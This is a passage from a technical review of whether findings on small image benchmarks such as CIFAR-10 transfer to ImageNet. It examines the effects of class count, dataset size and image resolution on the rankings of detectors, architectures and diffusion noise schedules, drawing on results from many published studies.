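The same group offered an explanation in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020). They trained two copies of a network from the same starting point, with the images in different random orders, and measured the error of networks whose weights lay between the two results. They called the starting point stable if the error didn't rise between the two. Pruned networks matched the full network's accuracy only when trained from stable starting points. A small MNIST network was stable from the beginning, while ImageNet networks became stable only after some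 training.

Rewinding made the procedure work but weakened the claim, because the full network has to train for a while before the small one can start. Training a sparse network from scratch remains difficult. *Sign-In to the Lottery* (Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) argues that the right signs for the starting weights would be enough, but its method for finding them helps without fully solving the problem.

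### When a later version succeeds

A failure on ImageNet is evidence against a particular procedure, network and set of settings. How far a later success supports the original claim depends on how much of that claim the new version keeps. Variational training kept its goal and changed the optimizer, so the early failure was mostly about optimization, and the promising results on small datasets were broadly right. Sign-symmetry and weight mirrors succeeded by dropping random feedback, which was the surprising part of feedback alignment. Their success shows that learning without exact copies of the weights can scale, but it doesn't support the claim that fixed random feedback is enough.

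Not all of these surprises are due to CIFAR-10. Deeper networks exposed the weaknesses of both feedback alignment and the original lottery ticket procedure on CIFAR-10 itself. A small dataset can also make a good method look bad, as happens with vision transformers, so it is risky to give up on an idea after one failure on a small or large dataset.

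## Experiments that change only the number of classes

When a method does well on CIFAR-10 and badly on ImageNet, the number of classes is an obvious possible cause, since ImageNet has 100 times as many. In *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?*, Deng, Berg and colleagues (2010) tested pre-deep-learning image classifiers on over 10,000 categories and found that a ranking of classifiers based on a couple of hundred categories doesn't necessarily hold with more.

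Researchers can test the effect of the number of classes by keeping only some of the classes in one large dataset, so that the source and resolution of the images stay the same. But dropping classes changes either the total number of images or the number per class, so the most useful studies hold each of these fixed in turn.

### From 50 to 1,000 ImageNet classes

In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) picked random sets of 50 to 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 700 training images per class, and measured how well the softmax threshold rejected pictures of plants, landscapes and textures. Its FPR95 (the share of unfamiliar images it accepts while accepting 95% of familiar ones) rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000.

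A second version of the experiment fixed the total at 35,000 training images, so each class had 700 images with 50 classes but only 35 with 1,000. On the plant photographs, FPR95 rose by 57 points, compared with 42 points when every class had 700 images. Both experiments start with 50 classes of 700 images each, so about 42 points of the larger rise come from adding classes and the rest from having fewer images in each.

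The true effect of adding classes may be somewhat smaller, partly because Huang and Li retrained only the last layer of a network already trained on all 1,000 classes. Even the 50-class detector had features learned from the whole of ImageNet, and features learned from many classes tend to be better. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* (2023) pretrained networks on parts of ImageNet, had them learn new classes from a few examples, and found that adding classes to the pretraining data helped much more than adding images per class. A network trained from scratch on 50 classes might therefore have been a worse detector, which would make the rise less steep.

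The second reason is that some test images resemble the added classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues pointed out that the landscapes include hayfields and that ImageNet has a class for hay. A network trained on 50 random classes was probably not trained on the hay class, but one trained on all 1,000 was. The plants should be less affected, because Huang and Li chose 110 species that ImageNet lacks, but FPR95 on the plants still rose from 21% to 63%.

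### Softmax with more competitors

Part of the explanation may be the softmax function itself. If the top logit leads every other logit by 5, the top probability with k classes is

p = e⁵ / (e⁵ + k − 1).

Since e⁵ is about 148, a correct class whose logit is 5 higher than every other class's gets a softmax probability of 0.94 with 10 classes, 0.60 with 100 and 0.13 with 1,000. The probability falls even though the lead stays the same, because each added wrong class takes some of it.

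Training can make up for this by widening the lead. A lead of 9.7 brings the probability back to 0.94 with 1,000 classes. Lower probabilities raise FPR95 only when the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. If the probabilities fell equally for all images, the threshold would fall too, and FPR95 wouldn't rise. With 1,000 classes, many familiar images resemble two or more classes. If a network gives two breeds equal probability for a photograph of a dog, neither breed can score above 0.5, and a threshold low enough to accept that photograph will also accept more unfamiliar images.

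The energy score, the logarithm of Σ exp(zₖ), avoids this competition between classes because it stays high when two logits are both large. If competition were the main problem, the energy score should do much better than the softmax threshold with 1,000 classes. In Huang and Li's tests on the full ImageNet, its FPR95 was 71.0%, only 6 points better than the softmax threshold's.

Their own method, MOS, puts similar classes into groups and applies softmax within each group. Each group also has an extra "others" category, and the network learns to choose it for any image from outside the group. An unfamiliar image should get a high "others" probability in every group, so the score is

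S(x) = −min over groups g of p_g(others).

On the full ImageNet, FPR95 was 40.0% with eight groups based on meaning, such as animals, plants and artifacts, and 68.3% with eight random groups. Random groups also reduce the number of classes competing in each softmax, from 1,000 to about 125, but they lowered FPR95 by only 9 points relative to the softmax threshold, compared with 37 points for meaningful groups. Grouping similar classes together therefore seems to matter more than reducing the number that compete.

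### A mathematical model

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied the effect of class count without training any networks. In their model, the features of each of k classes form a bell-shaped cloud of the same width. The centers of the clouds lie at distance r from the origin, in perpendicular directions, so any two centers are √2·r apart. Unfamiliar images form another cloud around the origin. The detector's score for a point x is

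S(x) = Σᵢ exp(−½‖x − μᵢ‖²),

where μᵢ is the center of class i. Let A_γ be the average contribution of one class to the score of points from a cloud whose center is γ away. A familiar point gets A₀ from its own class and A_{√2·r} from each of the others, while an unfamiliar point gets A_r from every class. The difference between their average scores is therefore

D = A₀ − A_r + (k − 1)(A_{√2·r} − A_r).

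A_γ shrinks with distance, so the last bracket is negative and D falls with every added class. For clouds of width 1, A_γ = A₀ · exp(−γ²/4). With r = 4, D is 0.82 A₀ for 10 classes and 0.10 A₀ for 50.

Morteza and Li also ran a simulation with r = 10 and 512 dimensions, and detection got worse as they went from 10 to 100 classes. Their formula can't explain this, because at r = 10 the extra classes change D by only about one part in a billion. More likely, an unfamiliar point has more centers it can land near by chance. Its squared distance to any particular center averages 612, but its squared distance to the nearest center is about 581 with 10 classes and about 562 with 100. A familiar point's squared distance to its own center averages 512. So more classes make unfamiliar points look more familiar, even when the average scores barely change.

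In the model, every added class is equally close to the unfamiliar images. In practice, adding more dog breeds probably does little to make a guitar harder to reject.

### Does the ranking of detectors change?

CIFAR-10 would still point researchers to the right detector if extra classes hurt all detectors about equally.

The ranking of methods mostly holds in the direct tests. On the plant photographs, MOS's FPR95 rose by less than 5 points between 50 and 1,000 classes, and MOS stayed ahead of the softmax threshold throughout. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Disentangled Foreground and Background Features* (Ding and Pang, 2024) compared the energy score with a version that also uses the background of the picture. Both got worse as the number of ImageNet classes increased from 200 to 300, 500 and 1,000, but the new version stayed ahead. However, each test compared a new method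 with only one baseline and was run by the new method's inventors.

A comparison of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, which differ mainly in their classes, covers more methods. The table shows averages over six sets of unfamiliar images. Morteza and Li reported these figures, which they took from an earlier paper.

| Method | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
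| Softmax threshold | 51.0% | 80.4% | 0.909 | 0.755 |
| ODIN | 35.7% | 74.6% | 0.911 | 0.774 |
| Energy score | 33.0% | 73.6% | 0.919 | 0.796 |
| Mahalanobis | 37.0% | 57.0% | 0.932 | 0.827 |

The four methods rank in the same order on both datasets by AUROC, but Mahalanobis distance moves from third to first by FPR95. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which used 100 ImageNet classes as the known data, shows a similar disagreement between the two measures. Its new method beat Outlier Exposure on FPR95 (63.6% vs. 69.2%) but lost on AUROC (0.808 vs. 0.858). A ranking change that appears on only one measure is weak evidence that the number of classes caused the change.

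Class count also doesn't explain why Mahalanobis distance did badly on ImageNet. Its ranking improved when the number of classes rose from 10 to 100, but it came last in Huang and Li's ImageNet tests, with an FPR95 of 81.7%. The experiments also used different networks, which matters a lot for this method.

In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) found a clearer change in ranking. Their method computes each logit as hₖ(x)/g(x), where hₖ measures how well the image matches class k and g is a scaling factor that the network learns to adjust for each image. The largest hₖ is the detection score. For hₖ, they tried an inner product (as in an ordinary last layer), a distance and a cosine. The table gives AUROC with a ResNet-34, averaged over their six test sets of unfamiliar photographs, leaving out two sets of random noise. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units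 during training to reduce overfitting.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | 0.898 | 0.766 | 0.751 |
| Inner product | 0.980 | 0.826 | 0.853 |
| Distance | 0.977 | 0.935 | 0.859 |
| Cosine | 0.973 | 0.925 | 0.868 |

The inner product version scores slightly better than the other two on CIFAR-10, so someone choosing by that dataset would have picked it, but it is about 10 points worse than the others on CIFAR-100. When Hsu and colleagues varied the number of classes within CIFAR-100, the distance and cosine versions were again the most robust of six detectors.

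Dropout nearly closes the gap on CIFAR-100, though, partly by improving the inner product and partly by making the other two worse. Dropout doesn't change the number of classes, so that number can't be the whole cause of the gap. Hsu and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting, which would be consistent with CIFAR-100's 500 images per class.

### Fewer labels for the same images

Removing classes also removes their images, so a network trained on 50 ImageNet classes sees a narrower range of images as well as fewer labels. Merging classes reduces the number of labels but keeps all the images. CIFAR-100 has a second set of labels that groups its 100 classes into 20 broader ones, such as flowers and fish. *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024) tested detectors with both sets of labels. The best AUROC for GRAM, which checks whether the correlations between a network's features look normal,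 was 0.821 with the 20 broad classes and 0.829 with the 100 narrow ones.

Using five times as many labels therefore did not make this detector worse. GRAM doesn't rely only on the top probability, so the softmax threshold might have behaved differently. But the result suggests that much of the rise in Huang and Li's experiment came from the growing variety of familiar images, which leaves fewer images that are clearly unfamiliar.

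### Five hundred networks on nine datasets

The strongest evidence that class count can change a ranking comes from ordinary classification. In *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021) generated 500 random convolutional network designs that varied in depth, width and other settings. They trained every design from scratch on ImageNet and eight other datasets, then calculated the rank correlation between the errors on ImageNet and the errors on each other dataset.

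They also made smaller versions of ImageNet by keeping all the images from 100, 10, 5 or 2 randomly chosen classes. The last column of the table compares each dataset with the ImageNet version that has the closest number of classes.

| Dataset | Classes | Correlation with ImageNet | Correlation with closest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects (beetle species) | 291 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
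| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| MLC2008 (coral reefs) | 9 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 7 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Natural (scenes) | 6 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
| Concrete (cracks) | 2 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Powerline | 2 | −0.44 | 0.29 |

A design's rank on CIFAR-10 barely predicts its rank on ImageNet, and some of the best ImageNet designs were among the poor ones on CIFAR-10. Matching the number of classes raises the correlation between the two rankings to 0.45, and the average correlation over the eight datasets rises from 0.19 to about 0.5. The designs rank almost exactly the same on Insects as on ImageNet, even though Insects has only 63,000 images, about as many as CIFAR-10, so a dataset evidently doesn't need a million images to predict ImageNet rankings well.

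When ImageNet was reduced to 100 classes, the designs ranked almost exactly as they did on the full dataset, but when it was reduced to two classes, their ranking was practically unrelated to the full dataset's.

Depth explains part of this. Across the 500 designs, deeper networks tended to make slightly fewer errors on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but more errors with five or ten classes. The correlation between depth and error was −0.21 on the full ImageNet, 0.25 with ten classes and 0.51 with five. Wider networks tended to make fewer errors at every class count, but the correlation between width and error weakened from −0.51 with 1,000 classes to −0.18 with two.

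### Fewer classes or fewer images?

The ten-class version of ImageNet has only about 13,000 images, so its small size could explain why it resembles CIFAR-10. To check this, Tuggener and colleagues made another version with all 1,000 classes but only 10 images of each, or 10,000 in total. They trained the 500 designs on it and compared the results with those on CIFAR-10, Natural and Powerline. The correlations were somewhat higher than with the full ImageNet, but far lower than with the ten-class version. They concluded that most of the increase in correlation comes from having fewer classes.

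The control is well chosen. The ten-class version has as many images per class as the full ImageNet, and nearly as many images in total as the version with 10 images per class. Of the three quantities, only the number of classes differs in both comparisons.

However, a network that learns 1,000 classes from 10 images each will be very inaccurate, and when every design does badly, the differences between them may be mostly noise, which would keep their ranking from correlating strongly with any other. Tuggener and colleagues don't report how repeatable the ranking was on this version. They did check this on CIFAR-10 by training two of the designs 250 times each, and the two ranges of error hardly overlapped.

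### Short training and small networks

Tuggener and colleagues trained the networks for only 10 passes through ImageNet, where 90 is a common minimum, and 30 through CIFAR-10. Errors on CIFAR-10 ranged from about 18% to 40%, while well-trained networks of a similar type get below 6%. The team therefore retrained all 500 designs on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes, and separately with a first layer better suited to tiny images. The best error fell below 10% both times, but the correlation with ImageNet didn't improve, so poor training on CIFAR-10 isn't the explanation.

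They ran no such check on ImageNet, where the amount of training varied along with the number of classes. Each design processed about 25 times as many images on the full ImageNet (10 passes through 1.28 million images) as on the ten-class version (40 passes). Deep networks often need more training, so some of the apparent link between class count and the best depth may be due to training length. On CIFAR-100, Natural and Powerline, deeper networks also had higher errors on the training images, so they were failing to learn the data rather than overfitting to it.

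All 500 designs come from one broad family and are small, needing about a thirtieth of the computation of a ResNet-152. They were also generated at random, so they include many that no researcher would propose. A low correlation across them doesn't show that CIFAR-10 would misrank two carefully designed networks, or two training methods used with the same network.

Even if the results are correct, the number of classes leaves much of the disagreement between datasets unexplained. The designs rank almost exactly the same on the 100-class version of ImageNet as on the full version, so having 100 classes instead of 1,000 hardly matters. Yet CIFAR-100, which also has 100 classes, has a correlation of only 0.60 with the 100-class version of ImageNet. The remaining disagreement must come from something else, such as CIFAR-100's tiny pictures, its 500 images per class or what the pictures show.

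## Experiments that change the number of images or the resolution

ImageNet has many more training images than CIFAR-10, and each image has many more pixels. Researchers can test the effect of the number of images by training on random samples of one large dataset, which keeps the classes, resolution and source the same. They can test the effect of resolution by shrinking every image. Neither experiment changes only one thing, because a smaller sample also has fewer images per class, and a network usually needs some redesign to work well on images of a different size.

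### Learning curves

A learning curve plots a method's error against the number of training images, n. Research on language models and ResNets has found that a power law fits these curves well:

error = A · n^(−a).

A sets the height of the curve, and a sets how quickly the error falls as n grows. The curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so the curves of two methods with different values of a must cross somewhere.

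Suppose one method's error after training on n images is n^(−0.2) and another's is 3n^(−0.3). The errors are equal when n^0.1 = 3, which means n = 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 images.

| Training images | First method's error | Second method's error |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 50,000 (CIFAR-10) | 0.115 | 0.117 |
| 1.28 million (ImageNet) | 0.060 | 0.044 |

Only the number of images changes in this comparison. With 5,000 images, the first method is clearly better. At CIFAR-10's size the two perform almost equally, and at ImageNet's size the second makes about a quarter fewer errors.

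Small changes to the constants move the crossing point a long way. If the 3 were a 2, the methods would tie at about 1,000 images, and if it were a 4, at about a million. The formula shows that changing the number of images can reverse a ranking, but experiments are needed to find out whether this happens at the sizes researchers use.

### Rankings on samples of one dataset

Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020), in *Small Data, Big Decisions*, looked for such crossings. They trained networks on random samples of MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and EMNIST (handwritten characters in 47 classes), ranging from a few images per class to the whole dataset. On ImageNet, they compared VGG-16, several ResNets, Inception and S3TA, which processes an image in a series of glimpses. They included S3TA because its unusual design made a crossing more likely.

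They chose the best learning rate separately for each network and sample size, and used the same number of training steps for all sample sizes. They repeated each experiment with 5 random seeds on ImageNet and 30 on the smaller datasets. They tried many variations but couldn't find two architectures whose curves crossed by more than the uncertainty in the results.

From this, Bornschein and colleagues hypothesized that if one network beats another on average at one training set size, it will do so at every other size. The hypothesis requires that both networks be large enough to fit the training data easily, that both have a well-tuned optimizer, and that all the images come from the same source. In practice, they counted a network as large enough if doubling its parameters brought no noticeable improvement. They know of no theoretical reason why the hypothesis should be true.

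If this is true, a medium-sized sample may be better than a full dataset for choosing between networks. With very few images, every network does little better than guessing. With unlimited images, all good networks should approach the same minimum error. The gaps between networks are widest at sizes in between, so random variation is less likely to hide them. On ImageNet, a sample of about 128,000 images separated the networks well, and ResNets needed 4 to 7 times fewer training steps on it than on the full dataset.

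The third condition matters most for CIFAR-10. The hypothesis predicts that a sample of 50,000 ImageNet images would rank large, tuned networks in the same order as the full dataset. It predicts nothing about 50,000 images from another source. So if the hypothesis holds, CIFAR-10's small size can't be the reason it ranks these networks differently from ImageNet.

However, this evidence covers only architectures, not detectors, selection rules or distillation losses. Small reversals in ranking could also have gone unnoticed on CIFAR-10, because the networks performed similarly and their results were noisier.

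### Vision transformers

The best-known example of a ranking that depends on the amount of data is the comparison between convolutional networks and vision transformers. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, which builds in the assumptions that neighboring pixels belong together and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. A vision transformer has far weaker built-in assumptions. It cuts the image into patches, often 16×16 pixels, and lets every patch exchange information with every other patch. It starts training without any information about which patches are next to each other, so it has to learn this from the data.

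In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) pretrained ResNets and transformers on three datasets and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. After pretraining on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, ResNets were more accurate. Transformers overtook them with the larger datasets, ImageNet-21k (14 million images) and Google's private JFT collection (303 million). With JFT, a large transformer reached 87.8% on ImageNet, compared with 87.5% for the best ResNet, and took less than a tenth of the computation to pretrain.

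The three datasets also differ in their classes and sources, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues ran a cleaner test with random samples of a single dataset, JFT. With 9 million images, a small transformer did much worse than a ResNet-50 that took about as long to run. With 90 million or more, the transformer did better. The ranking of a larger transformer and a larger ResNet reversed in the same way.

Even the smallest of these samples has seven times as many images as ImageNet. ImageNet was the small dataset in this comparison, and anyone relying on it would have underrated transformers.

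Both studies can be right, although this result seems to refute the hypothesis that rankings persist. The JFT experiment deliberately used the same training settings at every size and added no regularization for the small samples, whereas the hypothesis requires tuning. The transformers also weren't large enough by Bornschein and colleagues' definition, because bigger ones kept doing better on the full JFT. The JFT test measured how well the pretrained features worked on ImageNet with a few labeled examples, not accuracy on new JFT images.

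The hypothesis has not been refuted, but it is less useful than it first appears, because people comparing new architectures rarely know whether each one is large enough and properly tuned. If two curves cross, a defender of the hypothesis can always reply that one of the networks was too small or poorly tuned.

Poor tuning also doesn't fully explain the transformers' weakness on small data. In the comparison of three datasets, Dosovitskiy and colleagues tuned three kinds of regularization to improve performance on the smaller ones, but the transformers still trailed after pretraining on ImageNet, and the "Large" transformers did worse than the smaller "Base" ones. By contrast, Bornschein and colleagues made a ResNet-101 four times as wide and saw no harm even with about 2.3 training images per class. Extra size seems safer in convolutional networks than in transformers when images are scarce.

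The size of the dataset used for the final comparison mattered much less. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also fine-tuned their pretrained networks on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network and pretraining data | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest transformer, JFT | 88.55 | 99.50 |
| Large transformer, JFT | 87.76 | 99.42 |
| ResNet, JFT | 87.54 | 99.37 |
| Large transformer, ImageNet-21k | 85.30 | 99.15 |

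The four networks rank in the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, although the top three are only 0.13 points apart on CIFAR-10. Evidently, a small dataset can be used to rank networks correctly after they have been trained on a large one.

### Smaller samples of CIFAR-10

Programs that search for good network designs have to compare many candidates, so their developers often train each candidate on only part of the data. In *EcoNAS*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2020) tested how reliable such shortcuts are. They trained 50 random designs for 600 passes through all of CIFAR-10, then again with shorter training and with 100%, 50%, 25% or 12.5% of the images. The rank correlation with the results of full training fell as they removed images. For the same number of training steps, using more images with fewer passes worked better.

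This may be consistent with Bornschein and colleagues' results, despite the apparent conflict. Designs with similar accuracy can swap places by chance, which lowers a rank correlation even if the average order never changes. The lower-compute runs were also much shorter, at no more than 120 passes, and some designs may learn more slowly. The experiment shows that small samples rank designs less reliably, but it doesn't show that a different design is really better on them.

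A small sample of a dataset can rank configurations in roughly the same order as the full dataset but miss the best one. In *Data Proxy Generation for Fast and Efficient Neural Architecture Search* (2019), accuracy on 10% of CIFAR-10 had a correlation above 0.97 with accuracy on the full dataset. With a random 5%, or 2,500 images, the correlation was still 0.92, but the sample no longer identified the best configuration. Choosing the 5% more carefully raised the correlation to 0.965, and the sample again identified the best configuration.

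In knowledge distillation, too, removing part of ImageNet barely changed the gaps between methods.

### ImageNet at 16, 32 and 64 pixels

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of different widths (the number of filters in each layer) on their shrunken versions of the full ImageNet. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Relative width | 16×16 | 32×32 | 64×64 |
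|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8 | 32.0 | 50.2 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 43.1 | 60.5 |
| 5 | 33.4 | 54.6 | 67.7 |
| 10 | 40.1 | 59.0 | – |

Wider networks performed better at every resolution. The best learning rates also stayed in about the same range, even when one network needed up to 100 times as much computation as another. Chrabaszcz and colleagues concluded that researchers can do much of their tuning on small images.

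On their 32×32 version, the widest network had an error of 41.0%, almost the same as the 40.7% that AlexNet had achieved on full-sized images with about 50 times as many pixels. But AlexNet dates from 2012 and the other network is much newer, so the similar errors don't mean that the missing pixels are unimportant. In the table, doubling the resolution raises accuracy by 13 to 21 points at any given width.

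Some of that gain comes from changes to the networks, because the team added a group of layers for 64×64 images and removed one for 16×16. But higher resolution helps even when the number of parameters is about the same. With roughly 37 million parameters, accuracy was 59.0% at 32×32 and 67.7% at 64×64.

The best resolution also depends on the available training time. On one graphics processor, a network of twice the standard width reached 43.1% accuracy on 32×32 images after 1.5 days, while a network of half the standard width reached only 37.7% on 64×64 images after 2.1 days. With about five or six days of training, accuracy was higher on the 64×64 images, at 60.5% against 54.6%.

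This test of whether small images mislead researchers is fairly easy to pass. Few people would expect a narrow network to beat a wide one at any resolution, and the experiments included neither rival methods nor full-sized images. There is also less evidence on learning rates at 64×64, where the comparison across widths used only one rate.

### The same networks at 32 and 224 pixels

Few studies seem to run competing methods on the same images at several resolutions. Those that do mostly compare architectures or training settings, so they leave open whether resolution affects the ranking of methods for open-set recognition, active learning or dataset distillation.

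Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, came closest to addressing those fields. They studied the "tunnel effect", in which the last layers of a network discard information useful for other tasks, so features from a middle layer work better on new datasets than features from the end. Earlier researchers had found this effect with MNIST and CIFAR-10. Harun and colleagues suggested that if the effect is stronger on small datasets, it may explain why many methods stop working on ImageNet.

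They trained networks on ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes and about 127,000 training images, at four resolutions from 32×32 to 224×224. Each network had the same number of parameters at every resolution. They then froze the networks and trained simple classifiers on their features for eight other datasets, including flowers, pets and aircraft. The table gives average accuracy on those datasets, in percent. VGGm is a version of VGG, and ViT-T and ViT-T+ are small vision transformers.

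| Network | 32×32, no augmentation | 224×224, no augmentation | 32×32, augmentation | 224×224, augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGm-11 | 36.7 | 42.0 | 44.1 | 53.9 |
| VGGm-17 | 22.4 | 34.9 | 36.0 | 51.9 |
| ViT-T | 32.3 | 32.0 | 32.6 | 45.8 |
| ViT-T+ | 30.7 | 28.0 | 35.6 | 50.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 16.9 | 40.3 | 34.9 | 53.4 |
| ResNet-34 | 15.7 | 35.9 | 33.6 | 51.1 |

Without augmentation, the ranking of the six networks at 32×32 is almost unrelated to their ranking at 224×224 (rank correlation −0.03). ViT-T beats ResNet-18 by 15 points at 32×32 but loses to it by 8 at 224×224. With augmentation, the correlation rises to 0.71, and ResNet-18 beats ViT-T at both resolutions. Six networks are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but the training recipe clearly affects how misleading the small images are.

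ResNets and VGG networks also cause part of the problem by shrinking the picture in their early layers. This works for a 224×224 photograph but leaves very little of a 32×32 one. Harun and colleagues also tested a VGGm-17 without the first two of its five shrinking steps. At 32×32 without augmentation, its accuracy rose from 22.4% to 32.8%, close to the 34.9% of the standard version at 224×224. With augmentation, the same change closed about two-thirds of the gap. So most of the apparent effect of resolution here comes from running a network designed for large pictures on small ones. Chrabaszcz and colleagues had avoided this by adapting their networks to each size.

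Resolution had a modest direct effect on the tunnel. The share of a network's best transfer accuracy that remained in its final features didn't differ significantly between 32×32 and 64×64 images, and the difference between 32×32 and 224×224 was significant but small. Augmentation had a larger effect, raising the average share from 64% to 78%.

Harun and colleagues found that the number of images influenced the tunnel effect less than the number of classes did. When they divided 10,000 images among 10, 50 or 100 classes, more classes greatly weakened the effect. With 100 classes, increasing the number of images per class from 100 to 700 made relatively little difference.

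They also repeated a continual learning experiment from the original study of the tunnel effect. In that study, a network learned half of CIFAR-10's classes and then the other half. Swapping its last layers between the two stages didn't lower accuracy, which suggested that those layers had learned nothing specific to either task. On ImageNet-100, the same kind of swap lowered accuracy on the first task from 74.4% to 54.3% at 224×224, and from 64.0% to 37.6% at 32×32. Accuracy fell even at 32×32, the size of CIFAR-10's images, so low resolution can't explain why the results differ. The reason might be that the two studies used different networks, or that each ImageNet-100 task had 50 classes instead of 5.

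This is good evidence that CIFAR-10 can give a wrong impression of how networks represent images. The tunnel effect might explain why particular methods fail, but this is still a conjecture, because Harun and colleagues didn't test detectors, active learning rules or dataset distillation.

### Medical images at four resolutions

*Rethinking model prototyping through the MedMNIST+ dataset collection* (Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues, 2024) compared ten networks, five convolutional and five transformers, on 12 medical datasets, each available at 28×28, 64×64, 128×128 and 224×224 pixels. The team used pretrained networks in three ways: fine-tuning the whole network, training only a last layer, and k-nearest neighbors (k-NN), which gives an image the most common label among the 11 training images with the most similar features. The rank correlations in the table compare the networks' average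 accuracies at 28×28 and 224×224.

| Use of the network | Rank correlation | Best at 28×28 | Best at 224×224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.87 | VGG16 | DenseNet-121 |
| Last layer only | 0.90 | DINO transformer | DINO transformer |
| k-NN | 0.37 | DINO transformer | DINO transformer |

With fine-tuning, someone who chose VGG16 based on results from the smallest images would lose only 0.4 points at 224×224, which is less than the variation between runs. Doerrich and colleagues recommend small images for early experiments, partly because accuracy hardly improved between 128×128 and 224×224.

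That advice looks sound for fine-tuning but not for k-NN. With k-NN, one transformer moved from ninth place to second, and EfficientNet-B4 fell from third to eighth. Nine of the ten networks were within 5 points of one another at 28×28, so small differences could change many of the rankings. Averages over 12 datasets are also steadier than results on a single one. These datasets have at most 11 classes, so the experiment can't show whether small images would produce equally good rankings when the classes are as similar as ImageNet's dog breeds.

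The experiments also compared vision transformers with convolutional networks on the 12 datasets, most of which are small, one with just 546 training images. With fine-tuning, the three best networks at 224×224 were all convolutional, even though the transformers had been pretrained too. When only the last layer was trained, the two best were transformers. The ranking of the two families therefore depends on how researchers use a pretrained network as well as on how much data it was trained on.

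A more recent benchmark, *MedSegBenchmarker* (2026), ran 10 or 11 networks that outline structures in medical images, at 256×256 and 512×512 pixels. Higher resolution didn't always improve the results. On the NeoPolyp dataset at 256×256, pooling the pixels of all the images before scoring produced a different winner than scoring each image separately and averaging the scores. Seven of the 11 ranks changed, although the rank correlation between the two scoring methods was 0.95. A different winner at another resolution is therefore weak evidence of a real effect of resolution unless the margin is large.

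### A reversal in image generation

The clearest reversal caused by resolution comes from a different task, generating pictures. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and then creates new ones by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up in steps. During training, it sees mixtures of a real image x₀ and random noise ε:

x_t = √γ(t) · x₀ + √(1 − γ(t)) · ε.

The function γ(t), called the noise schedule, determines how often the model trains on each level of noise. *On the Importance of Noise Scheduling for Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2023) tested 12 schedules on ImageNet at three resolutions. The table shows four of the schedules. The scores are Fréchet inception distances, which measure how far the overall statistics of the generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. The numbers in brackets set the shape of γ(t).

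| Noise schedule | 64×64 | 128×128 | 256×256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid (−3, 3, 1.1) | 2.03 | 4.89 | 7.23 |
| 1 − t | 2.04 | 4.51 | 7.21 |
| Standard cosine | 2.71 | 7.28 | 21.6 |
| Sigmoid (0, 3, 0.5) | 3.12 | 5.71 | 4.28 |

The best schedule at 64×64 came tenth out of 12 at 256×256, and the best at 256×256 came ninth at 64×64. Across all 12 schedules, the rank correlation between the two resolutions was about −0.57. The classes and photographs were the same, but the 256×256 model had about 50% more parameters and trained for longer, so resolution wasn't the only difference.

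Resolution should still matter, because neighboring pixels in a large picture usually have almost the same color, while the noise in each pixel is independent. Averaging neighbors reduces the noise but keeps most of the picture. Shrinking a 128×128 image to 64×64, for example, averages four pixels into one, which halves the typical size of the noise. So the same noise schedule leaves a large picture easier to recognize than a small one, and the model trains too little on heavily obscured images.

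*Simple diffusion* (2023) uses this reasoning to correct the noise schedule. For a picture d pixels wide, it multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by (64/d)², so that the noised picture is as hard to make out as a 64×64 one. At 256×256, the factor is 1/16.

Chen made a similar correction by multiplying the image by a constant, b, before adding noise. The 1/16 factor corresponds to b = 0.25. With the 1 − t schedule at 256×256, the best values of b were 0.4 and 0.3, the lowest that Chen tried. Setting b to 0.4 improved the score from 7.21 to 3.52. At 64×64, the best value was 1, which means no correction.

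*Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) found the opposite problem with an earlier schedule, which worked well on high-resolution images but added too much noise at 64×64 and 32×32. *NoiseShift* (2025) reports that one later image generator, Flux-Dev, shifts its schedule according to image size, while another, Stable Diffusion 3, uses the same schedule at every resolution.

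## Do model rankings carry over, and how much is chance?

Most of the evidence so far concerns particular methods. Comparisons of many models show how well rankings carry over more generally, and how much they would change if researchers retrained the same models or tested them on different images.

### New test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been using the same CIFAR-10 test images for about a decade. Whenever someone keeps the version of a model that scores best on those images, part of its score may come from their quirks. This has probably happened more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, because each attempt takes much less computation. If the effect were large, CIFAR-10 rankings would be partly wrong, and that would be enough to explain why they fail to carry over to ImageNet.

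Recht and colleagues checked this by running existing models on new test sets. They took 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 from the original collection of tiny images and 10,000 for ImageNet from the photo site Flickr, and repeated the original labeling procedures as closely as they could.

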